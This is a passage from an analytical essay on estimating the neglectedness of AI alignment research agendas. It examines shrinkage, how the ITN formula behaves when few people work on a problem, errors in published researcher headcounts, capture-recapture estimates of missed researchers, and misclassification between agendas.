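Shrunken estimates also produce misleading rankings, even when the prior is right. To show this, Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, modelled kidney cancer in 3,082 US counties, drawing the true rates from a single distribution regardless of population. They then worked out which counties would appear in the top 10% by raw rate and by shrunken rate.

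| Counties | Average population |
|---|---|
| All counties | 80,000 |
| Top 10% by raw rate | 16,000 |
| Top 10% by shrunken rate | 190,000 |

Shrinkage replaced the small counties that filled the raw-rate list with large ones. A small county with a truly high rate rarely reaches the top because it has so little data that shrinkage pulls its estimate close to the national average. The same thing happens on maps of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Surveyors had measured few homes in much of West Virginia, so the shrunken estimates there would look uniform even if the true levels varied widely.

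For agendas, the equivalent of a small county is one that a survey can barely detect. If the counts of 3 and 4 in the earlier example were both correct, shrinkage puts the two agendas in the wrong order, because it adjusts the 3 to 5.6 and the 4 to 4.3. The adjustment was reasonable given what the surveyor knew. But its errors fall mainly on agendas whose members publish little or have no organisation supporting them, and some of those may be among the most neglected.

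The problem could be worse for agendas than for Gelman and Price's counties. Gelman and Price assumed that the amount of data was unrelated to the true rate, but agendas with few people probably also leave few public traces. The counts that shrinkage pulls upward most strongly would therefore often belong to agendas that really are tiny. A better model could give obscure agendas a lower typical headcount, but someone would have to estimate how much lower.

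Gelman and Price suggest sampling several complete sets of plausible true values and making a map from each. A county with no data would appear in the top 10% on about one map in ten, and one with plenty of data and a very high rate would appear on nearly all of them. If the model is right, a county's chance of appearing no longer depends on how much data it has. They admit that several maps would confuse most audiences, and they know of no satisfactory way to make a single map for general use.

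A donor who wants one ranked list of agendas faces the same problem. Raw counts favour agendas where the survey missed people, while shrunken counts favour small agendas that the survey covered well. Rank intervals at least show when the data are insufficient to rank one agenda above another, and the donor could then ask people working on both how many researchers each has.

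## The view that the formula fails when few people work on a problem

Asking an agenda's researchers for their numbers would improve the count, but some critics of the ITN framework think the formula itself is the bigger problem because it divides by N. Most of these critics were thinking of whole causes, such as animal welfare or climate change. Their objections are stronger for agendas, where N is often below ten.

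### Dividing by almost nothing

When nobody works on a problem, one more person raises effort by an infinite percentage, so neglectedness is infinite. Tractability is progress divided by the percentage increase in resources, so it is zero. *Against neglectedness* points out that a problem nobody has touched would therefore appear unsolvable. Multiplying the two gives infinity times zero, which is undefined. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the animal-welfare researcher saulius (2020) accepts that the formula is true by definition but says the model fails for a totally new cause.

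A reader of *Against neglectedness* replied that this rarely matters, because the framework works well when the proposed addition is small compared with existing resources, as it is for most people. But a single newcomer to one of the smallest agendas can double the effort.

The damage from a miscount depends on which curve replaces 1/N:

| People at work | 1/N | ln(1 + 1/N) | 1/(N + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
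| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

If a survey finds one person on an agenda that has three, 1/N overstates its neglectedness by a factor of 3. The formula for adding one whole person, ln(1 + 1/N), overstates it by a factor of 2.4 and is still infinite at zero. Adding 10 to the count, which gives 1/(N + 10), reduces the factor to 1.2. At 100 people the three formulas agree to within about 10%, so the choice between them matters only for small agendas.

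The last column follows from a small change to the logarithmic curve. Suppose N people produce

V = S·T·ln(1 + N/k)

where k is a constant, here 10. This gives zero value when nobody works on the agenda, and the value of adding a little more effort is S·T/(N + k). Using the same k for every agenda leaves their order by neglectedness unchanged but narrows the gaps. An agenda of one person then beats an agenda of three by 18%, so the larger agenda comes out ahead if it is 20% more important. Under 1/N it would have to be more than three times as important.

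### What the constant could stand for

Adding k = 10 to every count can be justified if k represents real effort that the headcount omits, such as past work, expected future work or relevant work by people outside the agenda. Otherwise, it looks like an arbitrary way to steady the numbers.

The case for past work comes from a model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Someone who has no idea how much work a problem needs can start with a power-law distribution and update it on the work already spent without success. If that work is W, the updated probability that the problem needs more than w units in total is (W/w)^α, where α controls how quickly the probability falls. The chance that the next unit of work solves the problem is therefore

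1 − (W/(W + 1))^α

With α = 1, that is 1/(W + 1), or 50% after one person-year and 9% after ten. The essay describes α as hard to work out from first principles and suggests estimating it from problems that people have already solved.

Past work counts for less when a newcomer brings a new method. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) compares this to fracking, which gave drillers access to new deposits of oil and gas. Earlier drillers had already taken some of the easy oil, but an estimate of fracking's prospects could focus on the newly accessible deposits.

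Future work matters because the value of joining depends on what would have happened otherwise, which Cotton-Barratt calls a key aspect of these estimates. If ten people are about to join an agenda anyway, a newcomer may mostly speed up results that the others would have reached. But a low headcount can also be evidence that few people will join later. In a recent essay on the framework, Donny Feng treats this as a separate argument for neglected areas, since nobody is likely to duplicate the newcomer's work.

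Work done outside a field's label is the easiest to overlook. Lizka gives the example of "improving institutional decision-making", where counting only the people who work under that label misses everyone else who makes institutions saner. A count of alignment researchers has the same problem if it leaves out academics who study related questions for their own reasons.

### Leech's estimate of academic work

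Around 2020, Gavin Leech, whose figures Hilton later adapted, tried to measure that academic contribution. Leech compared people doing dedicated AI safety work, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, with academics who worked on AI for other reasons. Perhaps a third of the dedicated work took place at universities, and Leech assigned it to the dedicated group to avoid counting it twice.

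The dedicated group was small. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and 37 of them worked on it full time. An annual review of the field's 2019 papers covered about 110 researchers. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the relevant share of their work as

C × CS × SL + S × SL

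C is the share of AI work that goes into making systems more capable, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of this adjacent work achieves a fifth as much as a unit of dedicated work.

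With invented shares of C = 90%, CS = 10%, S = 5% and SL = 10%, the relevant share is 1.4%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is 1,260 people, or 252 after the discount, which is more than either list of dedicated researchers. If SL is 1% instead, the discounted figure falls to 25.

Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of the dedicated group, even though the model left out industry, other academic disciplines and the most prominent academic safety institutes. Leech's range for the size of academia's contribution was very wide. Leech still considered the field as a whole highly neglected for its importance.

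Several readers thought the discount was too small. One argued that alignment needs focused attention and that people with other goals rarely help with its core problems. This reader guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Even on that guess, total effort is 1.4 times the estimate from counting only dedicated researchers.

Another reader was unsure how much value research loses when its authors don't have the risk in mind. The reader thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the example of 1,260 people, those discounts leave between 25 and 1,134 effective researchers. This 45-fold range is far wider than the 1-to-10 ranges that Shallow Review gives for small agendas.

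Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with the central point but said that most causes benefit from outside work, so AI safety should move down a ranking only if it benefits from it more than other causes do. Todd expected the correction to be largest for causes that look very small, so extremely neglected causes are less promising than they appear. Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and said the model would be much more useful if it used almost any measure of productivity instead of headcount.

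### When outside work is the larger uncertainty

Once k is in the formula, errors in k can matter more than errors in N. A 1% error in N changes 1/(N + k) by about N/(N + k) percent, and a 1% error in k changes it by about k/(N + k) percent. With N = 3 and k = 10, the changes are about 0.23% and 0.77%.

Suppose N has a log spread of 0.70, as before, and k has a log spread of 1.0, so k could be off by a factor of five in either direction. Together, the two errors give the estimate a log spread of about 0.8, nearly all of it from k, compared with 0.70 for plain 1/N. Adding the constant therefore makes the estimate much less sensitive to the headcount but no more certain.

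If k is the same for every agenda, this uncertainty doesn't affect their order, but k probably varies. One of Leech's readers described an explosion of academic and commercial work on explaining AI systems' outputs, and judged that more than 90% of it was of very little use for understanding how the systems work internally. Someone who counted all of that work would give interpretability a very large k, while someone who counted only work at the level of individual neurons would have found little besides the Circuits research. A theoretical agenda like natural abstractions may have a small k under either rule. An analyst might therefore learn more from a week spent deciding which explainability papers count than from a week spent tracking down two missing theorists.

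### When the third researcher achieves more than the first

Adding a constant still assumes that each newcomer achieves less than the one before. saulius doubts this for very new causes. saulius looked into problems such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first saw it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them, but then noticed how hard it is to start. Someone has to build up the knowledge from nothing, a new organisation can hire only beginners, and potential supporters have never heard of the problem.

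Others have made similar points, several of them in the discussion below that essay. MacAskill has described returns as an S-curve, with increasing returns while people work out how they can contribute. Todd has argued that a charity's fifth employee can easily achieve more than its fourth, because staff can specialise and spread fixed costs. The essay *Replace Neglectedness* gives the example of a task that needs two people. The first to join achieves nothing alone, and the second appears to produce the entire result. It can still be sensible for the first person to start if a second is likely to follow.

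A lone researcher on an alignment agenda could face the same difficulty, with nobody to check proofs, suggest experiments or take over when something else comes up. To illustrate, suppose N people solve a fraction N²/(N² + 25) of a problem:

| People already at work | Share of the problem one more person solves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 9.9% |
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% |

On this curve, a fourth researcher achieves more than a second one does. If a survey finds only one of an agenda's three researchers, the agenda therefore looks about 20% less attractive than it is, whereas under 1/N it looks three times as attractive as it is. Without knowing the shape of the curve, one can't tell whether the miscount makes the estimate too high or too low.

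On this curve, how much each person contributes also depends on how many people join at once. Five people who start an agenda together solve half the problem, or 10% each, while one person who starts alone solves 3.8%. A donor who can fund a team therefore faces a different choice from a student who can contribute only their own time. For this reason, a commenter on saulius's essay proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for one extra person or dollar.

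It is unclear how often small agendas have increasing returns. Feng expects diminishing returns where benefits are independent and additive, as with malaria nets. Alignment fits that description poorly because research results build on each other. However, newcomers to a small agenda can often draw on tools, mentors and employers from neighbouring agendas, so they have less to set up than people starting a new cause. saulius calls the argument minor and says the value of learning whether a new cause is promising can outweigh it.

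*Against neglectedness* describes another pattern, in which work produces almost no benefit until someone completes the last piece. If developing a vaccine takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it contributes equally. A research agenda aimed at a single proof might follow this pattern, and the number of people already working on it would then be a poor guide to the value of joining.

### Estimating the value of joining directly

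John Halstead argued in 2019 that effective altruists relied too heavily on the three factors. He saw no reason to calculate neglectedness separately, because anyone who knows tractability and neglectedness, as the formula defines them, can already work out how much the next million dollars will achieve.

Halstead preferred to estimate the effect of extra resources directly where possible. One of Halstead's examples was Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would save the equivalent of one life for every $2.50. That estimate doesn't require counting the people already working on asteroids or assuming diminishing returns. For a small agenda, a direct estimate would involve asking what the next researcher would do, who would supervise them and what the result would be worth.

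When a direct estimate is too hard, Halstead falls back on a framework from the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. It first compares causes by the ratio of importance to existing resources, then adjusts for other influences such as political opposition or the need for coordination. A commenter objected that one could define helping a single poor person who receives no aid as its own cause. Because the framework divides by existing resources, that cause would score infinitely well, although helping that person does no more good than helping anyone else in poverty.

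Halstead replied that this was an edge case, and that price elasticities have the same flaw but are still useful. The reply is less reassuring for alignment agendas, because researchers often name new ones and each starts with few people or none.

MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative they call leverage. As before, let W be the work done and X the progress made. Let W₀ be the total work needed to solve the problem and X₀ the value of X at a full solution. Then

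dX/dW = (X₀/W₀) × leverage

leverage = (dX/dW) / (X₀/W₀)

The ratio X₀/W₀, the average progress per unit of work, takes the place of tractability. Leverage is the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average. If returns are linear, leverage is 1 however many people are working. If progress follows ln(1 + W/10) and a full solution takes 1,000 person-years, leverage is about 22 at the start, 17 after three person-years and 2 after a hundred. If progress follows an S-curve, leverage starts low and rises.

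Leverage stays finite on these curves when nobody has started, and it doesn't assume diminishing returns. But calculating it requires an estimate of W₀, which for most alignment agendas must be harder to find than the number of researchers. Multiplying the two factors cancels W₀ and leaves dX/dW, the quantity Halstead wanted to estimate directly. MacAskill and colleagues still consider 1/W sensible and useful in many contexts, but *Replace Neglectedness* would drop it altogether.

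### Why defenders keep the three factors

Defenders of the framework answer that direct estimates are often impossible. One of Halstead's readers had trouble saying how much good an extra $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, but felt somewhat more confident estimating the value of solving the problem, the effect of doubling the resources and the amount already spent. The reader who defended the formula in response to *Against neglectedness* similarly argued that the factors cancel by design, and that people split the total into factors because each is easier to measure and compare.

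Large funders use the criteria this way. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes them as proxies for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, the criteria help the organization compare very different problems consistently, though over the last decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance.

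Tractability may also vary less than importance and neglectedness. On 80,000 Hours' scales, importance spans eight orders of magnitude and neglectedness six. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability spans only two or three for the problems people usually analyse. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable than normal needs ten doublings of resources, about a thousandfold increase, for the same progress that one doubling brings on a normal problem. Few solvable problems are much harder than that. But this argument assumes logarithmic returns, which critics dispute for small agendas.

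However, the defence doesn't depend on 1/N. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and adjusts tractability for indirect work, and says that counting both kinds of effort, weighted by usefulness, should give about the same answer. With k = 10, for example, an agenda of three people has a neglectedness of 1/3 by direct effort. A 1% increase in direct effort raises total effort by 3/13 of 1%, so tractability falls to 3/13 of its usual value. Multiplying 1/3 by 3/13 gives 1/13, the same as dividing by total effort from the start.

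If a survey counts one person when there are three and the analyst leaves tractability at 3/13, the formula's result triples. If the analyst recalculates tractability as 1/11, the result is only 18% too high. Published headcounts rarely come with a tractability estimate that changes with the count, so readers who divide by the headcount will usually make the larger error.

### Work done by AI agents

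A headcount also leaves out research done by AI agents, programs that can write code and run experiments with little supervision. Whether this distorts estimates of neglectedness depends on how the agents' work relates to the human researchers' work.

Suppose AI assistance lets each researcher do as much as m unassisted researchers. Total effort is mN, and a newcomer with the same tools adds m, so effort still rises by 100/N percent. Uniform assistance therefore makes no difference to neglectedness. But suppose agents also do the work of A unassisted researchers that would go ahead whether or not anyone joined. The newcomer's proportional contribution is then

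m/(mN + A) = 1/(N + A/m)

The agents' independent work has the same effect as the added constant, with k = A/m. If m = 2 and A = 20, then k = 10, and a newcomer to an agenda of three people raises effort by 7.7% instead of 33%.

Expected future work by AI could have a larger effect. Lizka warns that a problem people will automate as soon as they can is likely to receive much more investment later, so it is less neglected than it looks today. This doesn't apply to work that has to happen within a limited window. Some alignment research has such a deadline, because people need its results before they can safely hand the rest of the work to AI systems.

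A count of people also goes out of date more quickly when agents do much of the work. Hiring and training three researchers takes months, while a company with spare computing power could move hundreds of agents to a new agenda in a day. Surveys could ask each group what it spends on running agents, but converting that spending into researcher-equivalents would require estimates of m and A. Both are probably higher for experiments that software can check than for theoretical work, where a person still has to judge whether an argument makes sense.

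## How far published counts of alignment researchers are off

There are two main recent sources of headcounts for alignment agendas. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, counts the staff of organisations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the consultancy Arb Research, estimates the size of each agenda. Their figures for one agenda differ by a factor of about thirty, mostly because they count different things.

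Both counts describe the field in 2025, and nobody seems to have published a newer one that separates agendas. Olson's 2026 estimate covers safety staff at AI companies as a single group. In McAleese's model, technical FTEs grow by 21% a year, and the shallow review puts the field's growth at around 20%. At that rate, a count that was exactly right on publication is about 17% too low a year later.

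### What each source counts

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and recorded each one's founding year, category and number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). McAleese describes the FTE figures as intuitive guesses, based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profile and outputs. For the large AI companies, the guesses cover teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability but leave out staff who only sometimes work on safety. McAleese accepts that there could be many such staff.

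The dataset lists each organisation under a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the shallow review lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic. Of the 604 active technical FTEs, 190 (nearly a third) are in a catch-all category for miscellaneous research rather than under a specific agenda.

Arb's editors started from papers. They collected more than 3,000 links and used a language model to filter and sort them, but the model systematically left things out, so they went through the links again by hand. They spent about two hours on each agenda and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Shallow Review explains how the editors found and sorted papers, but not how they arrived at their FTE ranges. The editors say they mostly capture work that someone could already write a paper about, and warn that a researcher's absence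 from the review is not strong evidence that the researcher is irrelevant.

The review gives a range of FTEs for most agendas. Some have a single figure, such as 3 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. A few, including agent foundations, have no estimate. Ten agendas share the range 1 to 10, so they can't be ranked by size from the review.

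Adding up the ranges can count the same person more than once, because one person can appear under several agendas. Even without iterative alignment, the lower ends sum to about 1,140 FTEs, nearly twice McAleese's total. The ranges for the review's 14 interpretability agendas sum to between 384 and 934 FTEs, while McAleese counts 122 for interpretability. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, appears under five of the 14. Two of those five seem to contain a mistake, because "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60 FTEs, but different papers.

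### Where the two can be compared

A few of McAleese's categories roughly match agendas in the review. The last column shows the geometric midpoint of the review's range divided by McAleese's figure. The two estimates of neglectedness differ by the same factor.

| Agenda | FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | FTEs in Shallow Review | Midpoint ÷ McAleese's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 20 to 70 | 1.3 |
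| AI control | 11 | 5 to 50 | 1.4 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 to 5 | 2.2 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 4 | 10 to 100 | 7.9 |
| Provably safe or guaranteed-safe AI | 1 | 10 to 100 | 32 |

For the first three, McAleese's figure falls within the review's range, but this is only weak confirmation because the ranges are wide enough to include quite different estimates.

The gap on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, arises mostly because McAleese puts each organisation in only one category. Geodesic, with 4 FTEs, is the only organisation McAleese lists under chain-of-thought monitoring. The review's entry names a group called Aether and 13 individuals, several of them at large AI companies. McAleese counts Aether and OpenAI under language-model safety and Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research.

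Guaranteed-safe AI, which aims for systems whose outputs provably meet a specification, is a similar case. McAleese counts one FTE, at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The review also names LawZero and Max Tegmark, whose groups have 10 and 5 FTEs in McAleese's dataset under other categories. Including both groups in full would raise McAleese's figure to 16, within the review's range. Estimated neglectedness would drop from 100% to about 6%, even though all 16 FTEs are already in the dataset.

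These are differences of definition, so neither source is necessarily wrong. A count is wrong when it breaks the source's own rules, for example by leaving out an organisation that qualifies. McAleese's table may contain such an error, because it has no row for AE Studio. The review counts 15 FTEs on the company's "neglected approaches" agenda, which involves finding and testing overlooked alignment ideas.

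### Corrections from readers

Readers with some knowledge of particular organisations have disputed several entries. The oldest disputes concern Gavin Leech's count from around 2020, which included some strategy and policy staff.

| Organisation | Count | Listed | Reader's figure | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | McAleese, 2025 | 30 | 40 or more | at least 1.3 times too low |
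| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | McAleese, 2025 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 times too low |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | McAleese, 2025 | 25 | about 6 | 4 times too high |
| CHAI | Leech | 41 | 24 at most | at least 1.7 times too high |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Leech | 40 | 9 | 4.4 times too high |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Leech | 34 | 4 | 8.5 times too high |

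The figure of 40 or more for Google DeepMind is plausible, because the shallow review's partial list of safety researchers there has 29 names. The figure of 18 for CHAI comes from someone who works there. Using it would raise McAleese's total for reinforcement-learning safety from 29 to 37, almost exactly the midpoint of the review's range.

Leech had reasons for the high numbers. Leech included a research scholars programme at FHI expecting it to grow, but it didn't. The CHAI figure included PhD students. People with connections at MIRI had told Leech that it had many more researchers than its website listed. The reader who objected had taken the figure of 9 from that website, and another reader thought the true number was between 9 and 40, so the correction may be too low.

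Published counts of researchers at the Leverhulme Centre have varied widely. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) first listed 10, with a range from 5 to 70. Comments from readers brought the figure down to 5 and then to 4 within two days. Three years later, the new dataset listed 25, until a member of the centre's staff pointed out that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The centre employs many people who study AI, so the count depends mainly on which of them are included.

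By the readers' figures, three of the six disputed entries are off by less than a factor of two. With a log spread of 0.70, about two thirds of counts would be within a factor of two of the truth. Readers presumably write in about the entries that look most wrong, so the typical entry is probably more accurate than these six. A log spread of 0.70 therefore seems reasonable for a single organisation, and perhaps a little pessimistic.

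McAleese's 2022 estimates had a wider range for DeepMind than for Redwood Research, a small organisation with a clear staff list. The DeepMind estimate was 20, with a 95% range of 5 to 60 and a log spread of 0.63. The Redwood range was 10 to 20, with a log spread of 0.18. The 2025 table has no ranges, so the guess for Google DeepMind looks as precise as the figure for a three-person startup.

McAleese estimated in 2022 that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. McAleese calculated the range by adding up the organisations' lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds. That is correct only if every organisation's error goes in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 375.

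### Missing people

Independent researchers are easy to miss because they have no team page. In 2022, McAleese went through about six months of Alignment Forum posts and found about 80 authors who didn't work at any listed organisation. They went into the "Other" row, which was by far the largest in the table, at 29% of the technical total.

McAleese's 2025 table has no such row. It covers some of these people through training programmes such as MATS, but lists only two researchers individually. John Wentworth, McAleese's 2022 example of an independent researcher, is not one of them. Wentworth is the first name the shallow review lists under natural abstractions. Someone using the 2025 table to count researchers on that agenda would find no entry for it, so any estimate that divides by the headcount would be undefined.

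AI Watch, the database behind one of Hilton's three estimates, had the same weakness. In November 2022 a reader noticed that it lacked Wentworth, several other active researchers, and organisations such as the Alignment Research Center and Conjecture.

### Duplicates and entries that shouldn't be there

McAleese's 2025 table originally listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked about this, McAleese said it was a mistake, and the current table has one row with 30 FTEs. The correction removed 20 FTEs, about 3% of the technical total and 10% of the miscellaneous category.

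Traces of the error remain. The rows now add up to 629 FTEs, including closed organisations, but the stated total is still 645. The summary lists 67 active organisations, but the table has only 66. These discrepancies matter little for the field as a whole, but the same mistake with Geodesic would have doubled the headcount for chain-of-thought monitoring.

Duplicates also arise when a count combines lists of people with lists of organisations. An early version of McAleese's 2022 estimate treated the Alignment Forum as a separate organisation. A reader checked who wrote that year's top posts and found that four or five of the writers worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese then checked each author individually and arrived at the figure of 80 for "Other".

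The same estimate at first included 15 non-technical researchers at two organisations that turned out to have no full-time researchers. In the shallow review, software seems to have made up some details. A commenter from AE Studio found that its entry listed three papers under invented titles, though the links led to real work, and gave a placeholder as the link to a critique. The editors corrected the entry. The invented titles don't affect the estimate of 15 FTEs, but they suggest that nobody had checked the entry closely.

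### Closed organisations

McAleese's dataset keeps organisations that have closed so that the growth charts include them in earlier years. Three organisations with a total of 25 FTEs closed in 2024. Including them by mistake would raise the count for the whole field by 4%.

For agent foundations the effect is much larger. The three active organisations in that category have 8 FTEs in total, and MIRI's technical programme, which has closed, had 10. A reader who forgot to filter out closed organisations would count 18 FTEs and estimate neglectedness at 5.6% instead of 12.5%.

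Eight may also be too low, since researchers often continue after their employer stops. Shallow Review lists recent work by Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who both used to work at MIRI, under agent foundations. A headcount should include anyone still working on the agenda, even when their former employer is rightly removed from a list of organisations.

### Part-time work

Both sources are meant to give full-time equivalents, but the public evidence is mostly lists of names. Team pages don't usually show who works part-time, and author lists never do.

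Around 2022, Leech guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project, and that this came to about 350 full-time equivalents. Leech didn't want the second figure treated as authoritative, but if it is roughly right, counting people rather than full-time equivalents would overstate effort by a factor of about 1.7.

The shallow review lists Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind under four headings: chain-of-thought monitoring, debate, scheming evaluations and the post-training part of iterative alignment. Even if Shah worked full time on these alone, they would receive an average of 0.25 FTEs each. The only person listed under tiling agents is Demski, who is also listed under agent foundations. If Demski split a full working week equally between the two, the listed effort on tiling agents would be 0.5 FTEs, half the lower end of the review's range of 1 to 10. The neglectedness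 of tiling agents would then be 200% based on listed effort, compared with 100% at the lower end of the range and 10% at the upper end.

### Is the total too low?

The reader who noticed McAleese's upward revisions to past years suspected that each new edition includes people whom earlier editions missed, and that the latest count is therefore also too low. If so, the true total might be 50 to 100% higher than the published one. For technical safety, that would be about 900 to 1,200 FTEs instead of 604.

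The reader's example was 2016, where McAleese's figure had risen from under 50 to over 100. But McAleese had also changed the rule for estimating an organisation's past size. The old model assumed that each organisation grew steadily to its present size, while the new one assumes that it was that size from its founding. The new model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010.

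Applying both rules to the 2025 table helps distinguish between the two explanations. For 2016, the new rule gives 108 FTEs, while the old rule, with each organisation starting at 1 FTE, gives about 34. Since 34 is no higher than the earlier figure, the change of rule can explain the whole revision for that year. The old rule also better matches another reader's recollection that at most 30 people were doing this kind of work in 2015. It gives 25 FTEs for that year, compared with 56 under the new rule.

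The lists of organisations provide better evidence that people were missed. Eight university research groups in the 2025 table date from 2022 or earlier but have no row in the 2022 table. Adding their 70 FTEs to the 2022 total of 277 would raise it by 25%. This probably overstates how many people in these groups were missed, because the groups may have been smaller in 2022 and some of their members may already have been in the "Other" row. But it also leaves out any groups that McAleese had not found by 2025. If the 2025 total should also be 25% higher, the true figure would be around 750.

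### Estimating the people both lists missed

When two people independently compile lists of alignment researchers, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many researchers are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and check what fraction is marked.

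Suppose one list of an agenda's researchers has 8 names, another has 6, and 4 names are on both. The first list contains 4 of the 6 people on the second, so it seems to catch about two thirds of the people there are. If 8 is two thirds of the total, the total is 12. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ names and share m, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists have 10 different names between them, so the method implies that 2 people are on neither list. If the lists shared only 3 names, they would have 11 different names, and the estimated total would be 16. One fewer match therefore raises the estimated number of missing people from 2 to 5.

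Changes of that size happen by chance. If the agenda really has 12 people and each list is a random selection from them, the possible results are:

| Names on both lists | Different names found | Estimated total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 3% |
| 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 24% |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | 24% |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 3% |

The estimate is right less than half the time. Its typical error, measured as a log spread around the true value, is 0.23. Merging the lists and counting the different names has a typical error of 0.20, even though the merged list is nearly always too short. The statistician Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small samples adds 1 to each of the three numbers in the formula and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 11.6 for four shared names and 14.75 for three, and reduces the typical error to 0.19, barely better than merging.

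The method is much more accurate on large agendas. For an agenda of 120 people and lists of 80 and 60 names, its typical error is about 7%, while the merged list is about 17% too short. Unfortunately, either error hardly matters when comparing an agenda of 120 people with one of 12.

Mistakes in matching names have the same effect as chance. Some researchers publish under a pseudonym in one place and their own name in another. Shallow Review lists one author as "Max Harms/Raelifin", but a less careful compiler might have counted these as two people. In the example with 12 researchers, failing to match one shared name raises the estimate to 16.

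Lists of alignment researchers are also unlikely to be independent. Most compilers look at the same forums and websites, so they find the same prominent people and miss the same obscure ones. Suppose 20 people work on an agenda and half of them are well known. Each list includes a well-known researcher with probability 0.7 and an obscure one with probability 0.1. On average, each list has 8 names and they share 5, so the estimate from their overlap is about 13. That is closer to 20 than the 11 names on the merged list, but still far too low. If one compiler instead searches university websites and the other searches blogs, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

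Natural abstractions is a rough example with real names. Its entry in the shallow review names five researchers, and the list of outputs names nine authors. Four people are on both, which gives an estimate of 5 × 9 / 4, or about 11 people. But two of the authors wrote about similarities between the internal representations of different systems, and may not consider themselves part of the agenda. Without them the estimate is about 9. Both figures are numbers of people, so the number of FTEs would be lower. The same editors compiled both lists, so the lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, which makes the estimates too low.

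The method fails for chain-of-thought monitoring. McAleese lists only Geodesic under that agenda, while the review's entry names Aether and 13 individuals but not Geodesic. Because the two lists don't overlap, the formula divides by zero and implies an infinite number of unseen researchers. They don't overlap because McAleese counted Aether and the large companies under other headings.

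## How misclassification distorts the smallest agendas

A list that contains every researcher exactly once gives the right total for the field, but it can give the wrong headcount for individual agendas if it assigns some researchers to the wrong agenda. If an agenda is small, these errors can change its estimated neglectedness severalfold.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for example, counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs as interpretability, although *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is the interpretability team. If 4 of the 40 FTEs actually belong to chain-of-thought monitoring, moving them would raise that agenda from 4 FTEs to 8 and halve its neglectedness, from 25% to 12.5%. Interpretability would shrink from 122 FTEs to 118, and its neglectedness would rise only from 0.82% to 0.85%.

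### One category per organisation

McAleese also assigns each of Google DeepMind (30 FTEs), OpenAI (15) and the UK's AI Security Institute (50) to a single category. Together with Anthropic, they have 135 FTEs, or 22% of the active technical total. If 3% of those people work on chain-of-thought monitoring, that agenda's true headcount is twice the recorded one.

AI control, which looks for safety measures that work even when a model tries to get round them, has the same problem. None of the 11 FTEs McAleese counts are at the four large organisations, but the shallow review lists all four under AI control. If a tenth of their 135 FTEs work on control, the field has about 25 FTEs and its neglectedness falls from 9% to 4%.

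Counting a group's whole staff toward its main agenda means that nobody appears twice, so the categories add up to the size of the field. But an agenda that a large organisation pursues as a sideline loses everyone who works on it there, which makes it look more neglected than it is. The count for a group's main agenda can also be too high, because it includes staff who spend some of their time on other things.

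### Why person-by-person sorting has the opposite bias

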